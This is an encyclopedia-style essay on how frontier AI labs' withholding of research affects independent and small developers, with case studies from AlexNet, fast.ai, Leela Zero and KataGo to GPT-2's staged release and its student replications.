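# Effects of restricting publication of AI research on independent and small-scale developers

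## What can be withheld and what a small developer needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long posted their papers on free repositories, often with code and data, and built on one another's work. Since about 2019, the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, have gradually become less open. Some keep whole models private, while others sell access to a model without disclosing how they made it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to competition and worries about misuse. By 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was suggesting that the culture of open publication might have to end, and Anthropic had written that it rarely publishes work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up the field. Both statements appear in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing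 Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues.

Independent developers are individuals or volunteer groups who work on AI without a large employer's staff, money or hardware. Small organisations are start-ups, university groups and non-profits that cannot pay for a frontier training run. How much they lose when a laboratory withholds research depends on which parts it withholds and what they hoped to do with them.

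### The layers of a result

Training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, means adjusting a huge set of numbers until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and anyone who has the file containing them can run and modify the model. Producing that file takes training code, data, a long list of settings and usually many failed attempts. A laboratory can release the weights or any one of these other things without the rest.

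*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks releases on six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted in an application, accessible to other people's programs through an online interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale, with Google's Flamingo at the closed end, Anthropic's Claude 4 at the API level, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among the open-weight models, which anyone can download.

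Both scales grade access to a finished model. Someone who hopes to build a model also wants to know whether an approach works and what the training recipe is, meaning the architecture, settings, data mixture and procedure.

| What a laboratory may publish | What it saves an outsider | What the outsider must still find |
|---|---|---|
| The news that something works | Money spent on dead ends | Method, code, data, compute |
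| Training recipe | The search for good settings, which itself takes many runs | Code, data, compute |
| Code | Writing and debugging the training program | Data, compute |
| Data | Collecting, cleaning and labelling | Code, compute |
| Weights | The training run | Hardware to run the model |
| Access through an API | The training run and the hardware | A fee, and the owner's continued consent |

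The rows on recipe, code, data and weights follow a guide to model components by Seger and colleagues, who add that weights are useless without the model's architecture. With both, anyone can run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) using very little compute compared with the original training.

Even the news of a result, which seems to reveal the least, helps a developer decide where to spend. A team with money for one serious attempt gains a lot from knowing that the attempt can succeed. Wasil and colleagues judge that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably sped up the appearance of similar models, partly through publicity and partly through the insights and open tools that came with it.

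Withholding a training method raises costs for outside developers. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed on his weblog, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described what the company calls compute multipliers, discoveries that let it train the same model with less compute. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier reduces that to 25, but an outsider who doesn't know the method still has to pay for 100. Brown added that multipliers stack and that rivals find the advantage hard to replicate. He was addressing prospective shareholders, so his claims warrant some caution, but by the same arithmetic, secret methods and chip shortages still make each other worse.

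### Compute, money and tacit knowledge

Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). For training a language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four more, for a total of six.

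A small example is nanochat, a miniature ChatGPT whose complete code the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in October 2025. A hobbyist's page for his own copy, *nanochat* (HarleyCooper, 2025), lists 560 million parameters and 11.2 billion tokens. Training therefore takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × parameters × tokens). This is a little under half a petaflop-day, the unit used in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026). One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. Willison reported a cost of about $100 for four hours on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting model can just about hold a conversation.

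The rule is rough. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, leaves out the attention operation (the step that relates tokens to one another) because it usually adds less than 10%. It also uses a factor of 3 for Google's T5 models, which use only half their parameters on any given token. The formula covers only a single successful run, so it leaves out the compute spent on failed ones.

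Even when a paper discloses its methods in full, small developers still have to pay for compute, and that cost rises steeply with model size. HarleyCooper's page follows a common guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter, under which a model ten times larger needs ten times the text and therefore a hundred times the compute. At nanochat's prices and efficiency, training a model with 5.6 billion parameters would cost around $10,000, and one with 56 billion around $1 million. Seger and colleagues put the compute for a frontier model at $10–100 million in 2023 and cited projections of $1–10 billion within years.

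Papers also leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work. Seger and colleagues describe it as information that only certain researchers and engineers inside the laboratories have, and say it is often very helpful for training advanced models and sometimes necessary. It includes recognising which of several plausible faults has spoiled a run. People eventually write some of it down, but usually after those who needed it have learned it by trial and error.

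A person can have full access to a project's materials and still not end up with a working model. HarleyCooper had the code, data and recipe for his copy of nanochat. After a dozen tweaks, the files that split text into tokens no longer matched the weights, and his uploaded model produced gibberish. He could not find his original checkpoints (the saved states of the model) and wrote that he was unsure how to fix the problem. This is one hobbyist with a packaging problem, but an experienced engineer would probably have kept the checkpoints, which suggests that small developers can need experience as well as open materials.

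AI agents may eventually supply part of this skill. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday, trained on 310 tasks from 100 published papers. In each task, the agent must reproduce a figure without seeing the original plot, with limited time and compute. The paper also cites evidence that the best current agents do the engineering well but struggle with much of the science. If that holds, a lone developer can get cheap help with code sooner than with scientific judgement.

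### Using, modifying, replicating, advancing

Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't need the recipe, the code or the data. Either the weights or an API is enough, and the API is often the better deal for someone with little money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a component and making it accessible, and illustrates the difference with prices from early 2025. Running the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 on one's own machines took eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before servers and electricity. The API price was $1.10 per million tokens of output, so the cost of the chips alone would have bought about 230 billion tokens. Renting chips narrows the gap, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. API customers give up control, because the owner can change or withdraw the model, whereas a downloaded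 copy stays as it was.

Modifying a model requires either its weights or a fine-tuning service that the owner chooses to offer, and the owner of such a service can inspect the customer's data. Withholding weights therefore affects people who want to adapt a model more than people who want to query it. Fine-tuning can be expensive even for those who have the weights. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, full fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, or 41 H100 chips, which cost about $1 million to buy. Published techniques have made fine-tuning smaller models much less expensive. In March 2024 Willison described free software from Answer.AI that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards. It uses one technique to compress the model to about 35 gigabytes and another to split it between the cards, which have 24 gigabytes each. Seger and colleagues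 think a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough preparation for fine-tuning, though experience helps when a run goes wrong.

Missing recipes, code and data all make it harder to replicate an existing model by training a new one from scratch, but this matters only to developers who could have paid for the training run. An individual could not afford to train a frontier model even with the full recipe. For a start-up with investors, or a university group with donated compute, having the recipe may determine whether the project is feasible. Published weights remove much of the reason to replicate a model at all.

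The needs for an original advance, meaning a new method or result that other people adopt, are the least predictable. The developer needs to know what others have already tried and needs a model to experiment on, which may be small. Secrecy leads people to spend months on problems that others have already solved but not published. It can also cut off contributions from small developers to large ones. For example, the volunteer group EleutherAI assembled and released The Pile, a text collection that went into many later models, including Meta's LLaMA. Scale is still a limit because some ideas show their worth only in large models, so a small developer who has such an idea may never find out that it was good.

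### How a withheld result spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a method or model from its first developer to others. The routes differ in who pays for the training.

When a developer openly publishes a model's weights, others can download the model without paying to train it. A leak has the same effect without the developer's permission. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA's weights case by case, and within about a week the weights were on the open internet. Seger and colleagues expect more leaks because weights fit in fairly small files that people can copy without trace.

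Other routes, such as replication, require the newcomer to pay the full cost of development. In incremental research, a group slightly changes an existing method and produces something comparable or better, such as a model for another language. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently, usually because both have read the same earlier papers. Secrecy is less effective when multiple discovery is likely, because withholding a result won't keep it scarce for long if other groups are about to find it.

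A small developer can reduce costs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. API access can be enough, so the developer doesn't need the original weights or data. Model owners know this, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 let people download the model but forbade them to train other large language models on its outputs. Engineers who change employers also bring tacit knowledge that papers and weights files don't contain.

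A published method can also help small developers indirectly, when a larger organization uses it to train a model and shares the weights. OpenAI published GPT-3's method but kept its weights, and most researchers who wanted weights of that size had to wait until Meta trained a comparable model and shared it in 2022.

### Two opposed claims

One side holds that withheld research stays out of reach of small actors. Wasil and colleagues argue that careful information policies can limit how many groups know how to build the most advanced systems, and can widen the top laboratories' lead over their competitors. They see this as a benefit because they fear that the least cautious group will set the level of risk. They add that a laboratory can publish later what it withholds today, but cannot take back what it has published. Many defenders of openness agree that restriction keeps knowledge from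 small actors, but they object to it because, in their view, it stifles innovation and leaves a few companies in control. Brown's account of stacking multipliers, if it is right, supports the premise that both camps share. The gains multiply, so two fourfold multipliers cut the compute for a given model to a sixteenth, and an outsider who works out only one of them still needs four times as much compute as the laboratory.

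The opposing claim is that small actors will get hold of withheld research anyway. In a field with shared textbooks and tools, several people tend to have the same idea. Staff leave, files leak, and one developer can publish what all the others have withheld. Training also gets cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a theoretical $450,000 for an equally powerful model by September 2022. After that tenfold drop, a decent grant could cover a project that once required a corporation's budget.

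Whether these claims conflict depends on how long a withheld method takes to become available anyway and on which developers count as small. A six-month delay may ruin a start-up but barely affect a hobbyist. If a company with thousands of chips rebuilds a secret method, this shows that secrecy fails against companies with that much computing power, not that a small developer could do the same. A small team that rediscovers a method itself doesn't rely on others to share it, but one that downloads a richer competitor's reconstruction depends on that competitor's willingness to keep publishing.

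## Small teams in the years of open publication, 2012–2019

Until about 2019, students, hobbyists and small non-profits could build on the leading laboratories' papers, code and programming tools. Some beat much richer competitors, though many still needed hardware from someone else.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in a picture. Entrants in 2012 received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, won that year with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their entry, now known as AlexNet, was a neural network, a program that learns its weights from examples.

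According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards. The cards were GTX 580s, a gaming model with 3 gigabytes of memory, and a training run took five to six days. He spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it.

Programs in the ImageNet contest could give five answers for each picture. AlexNet got all five wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team called ISI. In ImageNet's own analysis, AlexNet did better than ISI in nearly all categories.

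Two Nvidia graphics cards were enough to train AlexNet partly because other people had already done expensive work. *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all*, a news article, describes how Fei-Fei Li of Stanford hired online workers to label 14 million images by hand, a job too large for a pair of students. Krizhevsky had also already written a program to run neural networks on Nvidia cards. The three researchers wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve their results. Companies could buy both, and Google soon acquired the company the three had founded.

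The Computer History Museum and a Google team did not release the original AlexNet code until 2025, after five years of work, according to the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*. Few people had needed the original. eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source* reports that the versions already on the web were recreations from the 2012 paper.

### ULMFiT and pretraining

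Computer vision researchers were already adapting networks trained on ImageNet to narrower jobs, such as sorting medical scans. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) applied the same approach to text with a method called ULMFiT. Jeremy Howard worked at fast.ai, a small, self-funded research laboratory that also teaches courses, and Sebastian Ruder worked at a research centre of the National University of Ireland in Galway.

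In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, which needs no labels because the text contains the answers. In the second stage, the same training continues on text from the task at hand, such as film reviews, so the network learns their vocabulary and style. Finally, the developer adds two new layers that output a category, such as "positive" or "negative", and trains the whole network on labelled examples.

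Fine-tuning can easily destroy what a network learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder reduced this damage by making the layers nearest the input change more slowly than the later ones. They also froze the pretrained layers at the start of the last stage of training and unfroze them gradually.

ULMFiT beat more elaborate systems on six text classification tasks, using the same design and almost the same settings for each. On IMDB film reviews, its error rate was 5.2%, or 4.6% when the researchers averaged two models, one of which read the reviews backwards. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse figures from a rerun of the published code, so outsiders could reproduce the method but not quite match the published error rate.

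Pretraining is the stage that takes the most computation, and *Low-Shot Classification* (2019) notes that ideally someone does it only once per language. fast.ai put its pretrained weights online, so other developers could start at the second stage with a single graphics card. Howard and Ruder had also saved work by using what others had published, taking their network design from a 2017 paper by Stephen Merity and colleagues and their Wikipedia collection from a 2016 paper by Merity's group.

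### ImageNet in 18 minutes

In 2018 Stanford University ran DAWNBench, a competition to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as quickly or as cheaply as possible. A fast.ai study group entered ten days before the deadline. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, the first reference entry had taken 2 hours 31 minutes. According to DAWNBench's summary, fast.ai and its students cut this to under three minutes, using eight Nvidia V100 data-centre chips, and cut the lowest training cost from $8.35 to $0.26.

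Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, reported reaching the required 93% accuracy on ImageNet, the harder test, in about three hours on one rented machine with eight V100 graphics chips. Intel took about as long with 128 machines without graphics chips, while Google took half an hour on a cluster of its own AI chips, called TPUs. The $25 was a discounted price for spare capacity on Amazon's cloud, generally about a third of the normal rate, so the full price would have been around $75.

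That August, Howard, his former student Andrew Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov, a researcher at a US Defense Department innovation unit, tried again with 16 of these machines. They finished training on ImageNet in 18 minutes for about $40 (Howard, 2018, *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*). Stanford's own first entry, ten months earlier, had taken 13 days, according to the slides *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*.

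Some of the speed came from the team's own ideas. They began training on small images and enlarged them as the network improved, a technique they had not seen anyone apply to image classification. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to squares when testing the network, which cut the time to the target accuracy by 23%.

Much of the rest came from other people's publications:

- Leslie Smith of the Naval Research Laboratory had found a way to train some networks five to ten times faster. Academic venues had turned his paper down, and no major software included the method. A fast.ai student implemented it within 24 hours of a class discussion.
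- Facebook had released PyTorch, the programming library on which fast.ai built its own.
- Nvidia supplied an open example of training with lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster on its chips.
- Amazon shared the code from its own 47-minute ImageNet run, including network settings that the team reused.
- Tencent had published a small change to the training procedure that shortened the run further.

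Bulatov brought experience that was harder to get online. He had run experiments on Google's internal computing system, and this shaped the software he wrote to manage many rented machines at once.

Howard concluded from the record that the claim "big results need big compute" had never been true in his 25 years in the field. His evidence supports a narrower claim. The August run used 128 chips, as many as Google's, and the team's advantage was that it could rent them for 18 minutes. Tencent had already trained ImageNet in under seven minutes with 2,048 chips. The competition also set an accuracy target that others had already reached, so it rewarded teams for matching a known result cheaply.

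### How self-play training works

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone and became stronger than any human player. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind described both methods in papers but did not release the trained networks, so anyone who wanted one had to repeat the training.

The network receives a board position and produces two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights are random at first, so it plays nonsense. Training then goes round a loop:

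1. On each turn the program explores possible continuations, starting from the current position and choosing one move after another until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the average value of every move on the way there. AlphaZero did this 800 times per turn.
2. The program picks a move, favouring those that the search explored most, and plays against itself in this way to the end of the game.
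3. It saves each position with two facts, how often the search tried each move and who eventually won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts come closer to the real results.
5. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

During the search, the program chooses the move with the highest score:

score = average value + c × probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

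Here c is a constant. The average value is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is higher for moves that the network rates as promising, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. A search that looks ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

Nearly all the computing goes into playing the games. A computer with the current network can play a whole game without contacting any other machine, so the work is easy to divide among strangers.

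### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto had been writing Go programs since about 2006 and had won medals with one in 2008. Within days of DeepMind's paper he had rebuilt the network from its description. In a message to a mailing list, Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, then estimated how long one good gaming card would take to repeat the training. A move took his card 9.3 seconds, against 0.4 for DeepMind, and DeepMind's program had played 29 million games. He assumed 200 moves per game:

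9.3 seconds × 200 moves × 29 million games ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto thought that 10 people might join a shared effort, or 80 with luck, so it would still take 20 to 170 years. Other programmers on the list suggested a smaller network and shorter searches, which he estimated could reduce the work by a factor of 32. He added that a larger network could later learn from the small one's games, so the early work would not be wasted. As he remembered it, the paper left out how the search should score a move it had never tried, and the volunteers had to work that out themselves.

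Leela Zero's public code followed DeepMind's paper closely, but according to its project page, "you still need the network weights." To help produce them, volunteers downloaded a small program that connected to a central server, played games in the background and uploaded each one. People without a suitable graphics card could follow instructions for using free trials of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

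Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level, and it had help from Facebook. Facebook had rebuilt AlphaZero's Go program as ELF OpenGo, using 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, and had released the trained network. Leela Zero's volunteers generated some of their training games with Facebook's networks, so the project doesn't reliably show what donated computers could do alone.

Gary Linscott, a co-author of the free chess program Stockfish, adapted Pascutto's code to chess, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's article *Leela Chess Zero*. He had already built the system Stockfish's developers use to test changes. Contributors to the resulting program, Leela Chess Zero, used their own machines or free Google credits, and in 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

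### KataGo

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, began experimenting with Go networks in his spare time. He soon had ideas that he could test only with self-play runs, and his employer helped him carry them out, as he explained in a post on the firm's blog, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. His program, KataGo, had a first serious run of seven days in February 2019 and a better one of 19 days that May and June. Wu's paper, also titled *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), compared KataGo with earlier projects, and he later updated it with the second run.

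| Go program | Hardware for self-play training | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (DeepMind) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 2,000 V100s | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero (volunteers) | Donated computers | Over a year | Not known exactly |
| KataGo (Wu) | About 27 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo was trained with about a fiftieth of the computing used for ELF OpenGo and ended up slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs did the same amount of search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of KataGo's weaknesses, lists KataGo's training total as 513 GPU-days.

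Howard's 18-minute run cost about a dollar per V100-hour. At that price, KataGo's 19 days of training would have cost around $13,000 and ELF OpenGo's training around $650,000, excluding earlier experiments. A determined individual could afford the $13,000, although Wu did not have to pay it himself.

KataGo reduced the computation needed for training partly by varying the length of its searches. Each game of Go gives only one result, so a network learning to predict winners needs many games. Learning good moves requires long searches, which slow the games down. AlphaZero used the same search length for every move, while KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and learned only from the positions it had searched thoroughly.

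Another change let the network learn more from each game by training it to also predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If KataGo misjudged one corner, the error appeared in its predictions for that corner, whereas the mistake could not be located from the loss of a game alone.

Wu tested the changes by removing them one at a time in runs of about two days. Predicting score and ownership sped up learning by a factor of 1.65, and varying the search length by 1.37. The speedups from all the changes he tested multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspected that some changes help more in longer runs and that differences in engineering explain part of the gap, but he lacked the hardware to check by repeating Facebook's or DeepMind's training. His estimate that KataGo was ten times as efficient as Leela Zero is even rougher, because bugs had slowed the first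 part of Leela Zero's run.

Wu could play KataGo against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero because their weights were public, but not against AlphaZero, because DeepMind had not released its networks. In 2026 Eric Jang, a former Google researcher who had rebuilt a Go program himself, still could not say whether KataGo or AlphaZero was stronger.

By June 2020 a longer run on about 46 chips, again with support from Jane Street, had made KataGo stronger than Leela Zero's best networks. Other researchers then built on it. The attacks in *Adversarial Policies* depended on a strong program that anyone could download. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) names KataGo as its closest practical precedent, but cautions that methods that save computing in Go may not work as well in chess.

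The cost of building a program like AlphaGo has kept falling. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Jang told Dwarkesh that AI coding tools had reduced work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars to "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". Jang claims on his project page, *AutoGo*, that his best network wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release.

### How independent they were

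Few of these people were fully independent developers. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet at home, but he and Sutskever had a university's support and one of the field's most experienced researchers as their supervisor. Howard's laboratory was self-funded, but its April DAWNBench entries ran partly on credits donated by Amazon, and the Defense Department employed one of the three people who set the August record. Wu came up with the idea for KataGo on his own time but trained it on hardware his employer paid for. A company that rents out chips donated Jang's computing.

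Minigo was another attempt to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. Its developers called it "an independent effort by Go enthusiasts" and in the same sentence acknowledged resources from Google.

Leela Zero comes closest to being independent in the plain sense of the word, because its volunteers supplied most of the computing and nobody could order them to continue. But a volunteer project can still come to depend on a few people. KataGo opened its training to the public in November 2020, and by April 2026 its training site listed 1,385 contributors and 93 million games. Only 51 people had contributed in the latest week, and one of them had produced 60% of that week's games. A Go company had sponsored the two newest networks.

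Small teams mostly did not need permission to build on published research. Pascutto did not have to ask DeepMind before rebuilding its network, and Howard could use Tencent's technique as soon as he had read about it. The teams still needed money and machines, which they got through employers, sponsors or volunteers.

### The failures nobody recorded

These projects are known because they worked. Someone who spent a year training networks at home and got nowhere probably wrote no paper, so we can't judge from the successes how likely a small team was to succeed.

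Contest registrations give a partial record of teams that never submitted a result. The ImageNet contest that AlexNet won had 107 registrations but only 30 submissions (ImageNet, 2012), so most registrations evidently led to no submission. Some of those who registered may only have wanted the data, and a missing entry doesn't show how much its team had to spend.

Howard's argument against big computing has the same weakness, because his examples are all ideas that caught on. He listed several that had needed no large machines, among them dropout and batch normalisation, two techniques that make networks easier to train. Batch normalisation also came from researchers at Google, so an invention that takes little computing to test may still come from a large company. This distinction matters for later estimates of the computing behind inventions such as the Transformer, the network design used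 in modern language models.

The record also omits people who never tried. Howard met researchers who had given up on ambitious work because they assumed it required a room full of graphics chips. If some of them were wrong, small teams could have done more than the known successes suggest. Unrecorded failures have the opposite effect, making success look easier than it was. Nobody knows how many people never tried or how many failed without leaving a record.

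## GPT-2: the first large model held back, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it, citing the danger of misuse. DeepMind had also withheld AlphaZero's networks, but not for that stated reason. By the end of August, students in Germany and the United States had separately trained models the same size as GPT-2.

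### The announcement

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The text came from 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the model as a scaled-up version of the earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and could translate and summarise a little without being trained to.

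OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code. It said it feared that people would automate fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

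The next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, whose ULMFiT method was a forerunner of this kind of model, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the first GPT on eight graphics chips in a month, so he reasoned that a model ten times larger would need 80 chips for a month. At Amazon's price for spare capacity, that would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice as much with trial and error. A developer willing to wait could instead buy eight gaming cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and train for ten months.

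Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the pause. He was less happy that small organisations would have to wait because they could not spend $100,000, which a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily do. He thought the best defences would come from a broad community with the same tools. He remarked that the hardest step in technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, which OpenAI had already done in public. He was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model.

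Other researchers were split over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released the remaining GPT-2 models in order of size: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It explained the May release partly by noting that many others could already train a model of that size. With the May model, it also released a large set of sample outputs and part of the training text so that outsiders could work on detecting machine-written text.

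A few outsiders got the larger models early. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, name four partners, all at universities or research institutes, and summarise the contract. A partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The contract left the partner's liability unlimited.

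A start-up planning a product could not have worked under those terms, and a hobbyist would have been unwise to sign them. Solaiman and her co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, recognized part of the problem. They wrote that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power, and they cited Yaroslav Bulatov, who had helped train a model on ImageNet in 18 minutes, on the cost of compute.

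Small developers still had the smaller models. By November, people had used GPT-2 for code completion, grammar correction, poetry, chatbots and a text adventure game, and the start-up Hugging Face had adapted the 124-million-parameter version to run on iPhones. It is hard to say how much the largest model would have improved these products, but a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University gives one indication. Respondents rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. By that measure, the 774-million-parameter model, which developers could download from August, was nearly as good as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

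OpenAI had by then found no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted it could not see every threat. Other groups had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that such releases still had no standard length, and that research on a model's social effects can take weeks to years.

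Five years after the decision, Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff behind it, still wanted governments to monitor the spread of AI. But he thought that people in his position had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

### Connor Leahy's copy

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it on 1 July. Leahy, who helped found the volunteer group EleutherAI a year later, had no funding and had taught himself machine learning. When he started, he had never used a Transformer or Google's TPU chips.

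Leahy got the chips from Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends computing power to researchers. Whenever he ran short, he told the staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. By his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he ended up with a more powerful cluster than OpenAI's. The training run took about a week. He worked around 200 hours on the project and spent €600–800 of his own money on cloud services to build the dataset and test his code.

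OpenAI's paper left out details, so he had to guess how quickly OpenAI had changed the weights at each stage of training and how it had joined separate texts together. OpenAI's method for adjusting the weights, Adam, needed more memory than his chips had, so he used Adafactor instead. He also lost hours to a Google function for linking several TPUs that was documented but had never been implemented.

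A week after the announcement, Leahy decided to keep the model private. Three people from OpenAI had talked with him for an hour, which left him impressed but unconvinced. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy (2019) explained that GPT-2 was no longer the main issue for him. He argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be used to delaying releases without being ridiculed or losing their careers. If outsiders overrode every cautious decision they disagreed with, he thought, laboratories would compete to be less careful. He stood by most of what he had written in favour of release.

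The model performed poorly. Researchers often grade language models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely words. With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that his model scored 43.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. In his *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), he doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

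He had announced a success before measuring it properly. Some of his test text had slipped into the training data, and he had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He believed the faults in his training setup were easy to fix, but he did not fix them, so this was never tested. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called his decision purely symbolic, because the model posed no real risk, and pointed out that people without corporate backing might still have learned something from it.

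### Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen's copy

Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They published their model in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and some three months before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, describe how they rebuilt the training data, starting from free software that others had written for the purpose:

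1. They took an existing archive of Reddit posts and collected the links from every post with more than three upvotes.
2. They threw out links to videos, PDFs and other files with little usable text. They also removed Wikipedia, because many standard tests draw on it.
3. They extracted the main text of each page and kept only pages in English.
4. To find near-duplicates, they compared documents by the short sequences they had in common and removed those that were more than 50% similar.
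5. They dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted their training program from Grover, a University of Washington model whose code had been published. Grover's makers had built it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Gokaslan and Cohen changed the training objective to match GPT-2's, kept nearly all of Grover's settings, and split the text into tokens with the encoder that OpenAI had released with the small models.

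They valued the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's guess in February, though Google donated it through the programme that had helped Leahy. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they tried without success to contact the GPT-2 researchers with questions.

The students also released their dataset, OpenWebText, which gave other developers a substitute for the text that OpenAI had withheld. Mintlify's *reproducing gpt2*, a guide to training the smallest GPT-2, begins with downloading the dataset, which contains 8 million documents and about 9 billion tokens.

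### How much the copies prove

Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do what they had done. They had good evidence that two capable beginners could rebuild the model, but the pair had a great deal of help. OpenAI had published the architecture and reported that scaling it up worked. The Grover team had supplied working code and good settings for a model of similar size. Google had donated the use of its chips, which would otherwise have cost $50,000, more than most students could pay.

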